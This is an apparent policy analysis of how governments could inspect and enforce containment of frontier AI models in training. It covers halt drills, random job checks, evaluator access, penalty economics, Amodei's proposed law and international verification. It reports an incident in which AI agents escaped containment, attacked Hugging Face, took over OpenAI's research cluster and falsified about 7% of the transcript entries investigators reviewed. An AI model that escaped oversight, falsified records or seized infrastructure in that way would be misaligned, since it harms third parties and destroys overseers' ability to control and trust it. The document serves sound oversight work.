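An inspector can check the parts of containment that leave evidence:

| Check | What an inspector could learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Which services cross the boundary, and who can change them | Unknown flaws in those services, or a connection that someone opens next week |
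| Results of attacks on the boundary | Which routes the testers found, and whether staff closed them | Routes that the testers missed or did not report |
| Logs | How quickly staff responded to past alerts | Actions that nobody recorded, or records that an agent falsified |
| Halt drill | How long a run takes to stop after an unannounced false alarm | Whether staff would order a stop when it was expensive |

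The halt drill is probably the best value. It takes minutes, needs no access to trade secrets and is difficult to fake.

Inspectors can't examine every job, but they can choose some at random. If 5% of a developer's jobs lack a proper barrier, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one job in 1,000 lacks a barrier, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it. July's attack on Hugging Face grew out of one evaluation, so a single missed job can lead to an attack.

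Random checks also depend on a complete list of jobs. A developer could leave a secret model off the list, but it couldn't easily hide the electricity the model uses. If a data centre draws enough power for 100,000 processors and the listed jobs account for 80,000, the inspector can ask what the other 20,000 are doing.

Inspectors with records like these could also check whether a developer kept a promise to wait. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and that it won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. An inspector could see when the processors started running, but not whether Anthropic had planned to begin in November.

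Inspection creates its own security risk, because a full map of a developer's network and its known weaknesses would be useful to a thief. The inspector's computers would need to be as well protected as the developer's.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the best example so far of outsiders inspecting a containment failure. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

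OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The private version of the report quoted agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations. But the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

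The investigators learned a lot about how the agents behaved, but their terms of reference did not allow them to ask whether OpenAI's barriers were now adequate, which is the first question an inspector enforcing a containment rule would have to ask.

A few weeks earlier METR had said that investigators in such cases should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In August the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but they couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

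The volume of evidence caused as much trouble as the restrictions. On the first two visits the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of the eventual total, and they substantially revised their account after each return visit. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, in what looked like small experiments. An inspector therefore needs records that agents cannot alter, and preferably a model that took no part in the attack to read them.

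The investigators also admit that the need to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not have this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies refused, the law should require it for incidents above a set severity.

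Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report also omitted the instructions the company had given the agents.

Anthropic offered better terms in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which conducts narrow reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission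 to publish.

Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can change the terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, doubts that this is enough and calls the evaluator METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but says companies have not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

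Access also achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings. The White House accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares frameworks proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Under OpenAI's, evaluators could not block a deployment, while under Anthropic's, the government could block or reverse one. The paper adds that OpenAI's framework depends on thresholds and assessor institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

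### Why each developer gains by skipping containment

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two developers would each earn $1,000 million a year if neither had to pay for containment or suffered an escape. The other figures are equally invented:

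- Containment costs a developer $100 million a year.
- A developer that skips it while its rival does not brings out models sooner, and takes $300 million of the rival's profit.
- Each developer that skips it causes escapes that cost both developers an expected $100 million, through lost customers and public distrust.

Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B contains | B skips |
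|---|---|---|
| **A contains** | A 900, B 900 | A 500, B 1,200 |
| **A skips** | A 1,200, B 500 | A 800, B 800 |

Whether or not B contains its models, A earns 300 more by skipping containment (1,200 instead of 900 if B contains, 800 instead of 500 if B skips). B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 800 each, although each would have earned 900 if both had contained their models. The table leaves out the harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

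A fine changes the developer's choice if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the $300 million gain. If inspectors catch nine offenders in ten, a fine just above $333 million is enough. If they catch half, the fine has to exceed $600 million, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed $3 billion, which is three times the developer's profit in a year with neither containment nor escapes.

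California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter these developers, unless a court counts hundreds of violations. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Even if every offender were caught, that would only equal the gain from skipping containment. In June, Anthropic proposed penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Rising penalties help because inspectors get several chances to catch a developer that skips containment every year.

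A regulator could also stop the offender's training for a few months. This penalty grows with the offence, because the developer loses some or all of the lead it gained by skipping containment, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate what that lead was worth.

With an expected penalty of $350 million, both developers contain their models, pay no fine and earn $900 million each, which is $100 million more than when both skipped containment. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it, provided the law also restricts its rival. Amodei makes this argument, writing that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that a single company can undo a voluntary pledge by breaking it.

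Sacks in effect disputes the numbers in the table. In a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, because their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that customers already punish unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would bring huge product-liability claims. In the game, skipping containment saves a developer $100 million and wins it $300 million from its rival. If escapes by a developer's own models cost it more than $400 million a year, it would choose containment without any law.

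He may well be right about products. OpenAI paused training twice without a legal order, so a large developer can evidently afford some caution. But it did so after an escape, and customers cannot avoid an unreliable research model if they don't know it exists. His claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly also looks doubtful. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one leads an index of coding agents.

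Developers could try to agree on containment among themselves. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged them to work together. But an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, and Sacks accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei published an outline for a US law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

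1. Developers must assess the risks of their models, including internal ones.
2. Independent bodies test the models and audit the developers, and the government can block a model that it judges unsafe.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
4. A developer has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next.
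5. Above certain levels of capability, the government can stop training or release if the developer lacks adequate safeguards, even if nobody has identified an immediate danger.

The plan's first and third principles would help containment most, because evaluators would see internal models during training. The fifth would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their barriers were good enough. The waiting period is less relevant, since an agent can escape during it.

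Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. He argues that they can absorb fixed costs that would crush the makers of small custom models. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt the smaller company, though according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from the burden. Each exemption also reopens the coverage gap, because an exempt small company may have the weakest containment of all.

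The people making these arguments have interests of their own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but objects to letting Amodei shape it while his company is winning the race. Sacks's investment firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The same article reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX helped to stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator. This complicates the charge of capture, because the three would have had less reason to fight such regulation if it simply favoured large companies.

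Sacks also predicts a "DMV for AI", a comparison with the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects every model to wait for a government test while China catches up. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the comparison. The objection is stronger against approving every release than against inspecting containment, because inspectors could work while training continued. But a regulator with too few staff would cause delays under either system.

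Fixed rules could also preserve poor methods. If a regulator had approved off-the-shelf virtual machines in 2017, developers might still be using them to comply, long after they had become inadequate for containing agents. A developer with a better design would have to persuade an inspector who knew only the approved one. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making approvals expire, perhaps annually, and by having the regulator judge new designs on how well they withstand attack. That gives the regulator more discretion, which worries Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder who says that Amodei's plan makes the regulator its single point of failure.

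Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would remove the need to contain such systems, but the government would need much the same inspections to enforce it.

### Containment across borders

China, like the EU and the US, has no binding containment rule for models in training. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public and exempt models that a developer uses only internally. A Chinese safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control as a risk, but it is non-binding guidance.

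Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If those are no further behind, a dangerous ability that an American developer contains today could be available to download within about a year. The open-weight gap may be somewhat larger, because companies do not always publish their best models. American containment rules would still allow time to repair vulnerable software before models with that ability became widely available.

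America's lead over China also limits how much delay American developers will accept. A single 90-day halt to progress would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead, or half of a six-month one. Amodei's waiting period should use up less, because other research could continue. He also wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China, which would help preserve the lead. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

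There are several proposals for international checks on AI. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US and China jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on verification.

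Verifying containment abroad would be harder than verifying a limit on computing. Governments can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its power use, but not to check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, which an engineer can open in minutes. Foreign inspectors would need to enter the building and study the network, and rival governments are unlikely to allow that while each suspects the other of trying to steal model weights. Two countries could more easily exchange test methods and inspect their own developers, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

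Incident reports are easier to check because escapes often leave evidence with the victim. Hugging Face detected July's attack before OpenAI did. If a Chinese agent broke into an American company, American investigators could compare their own records with China's report. They would miss escapes that harmed nobody outside China and attacks that victims never noticed.

China also has reasons to contain its models without a treaty. A Chinese developer's agents could take over part of the developer's own network, as OpenAI's did. A government can require containment to protect its own networks even if rival governments do not. But its developers would still face the choice in the game of whether to skip containment, and a government that cares most about winning the race may not punish those that do.
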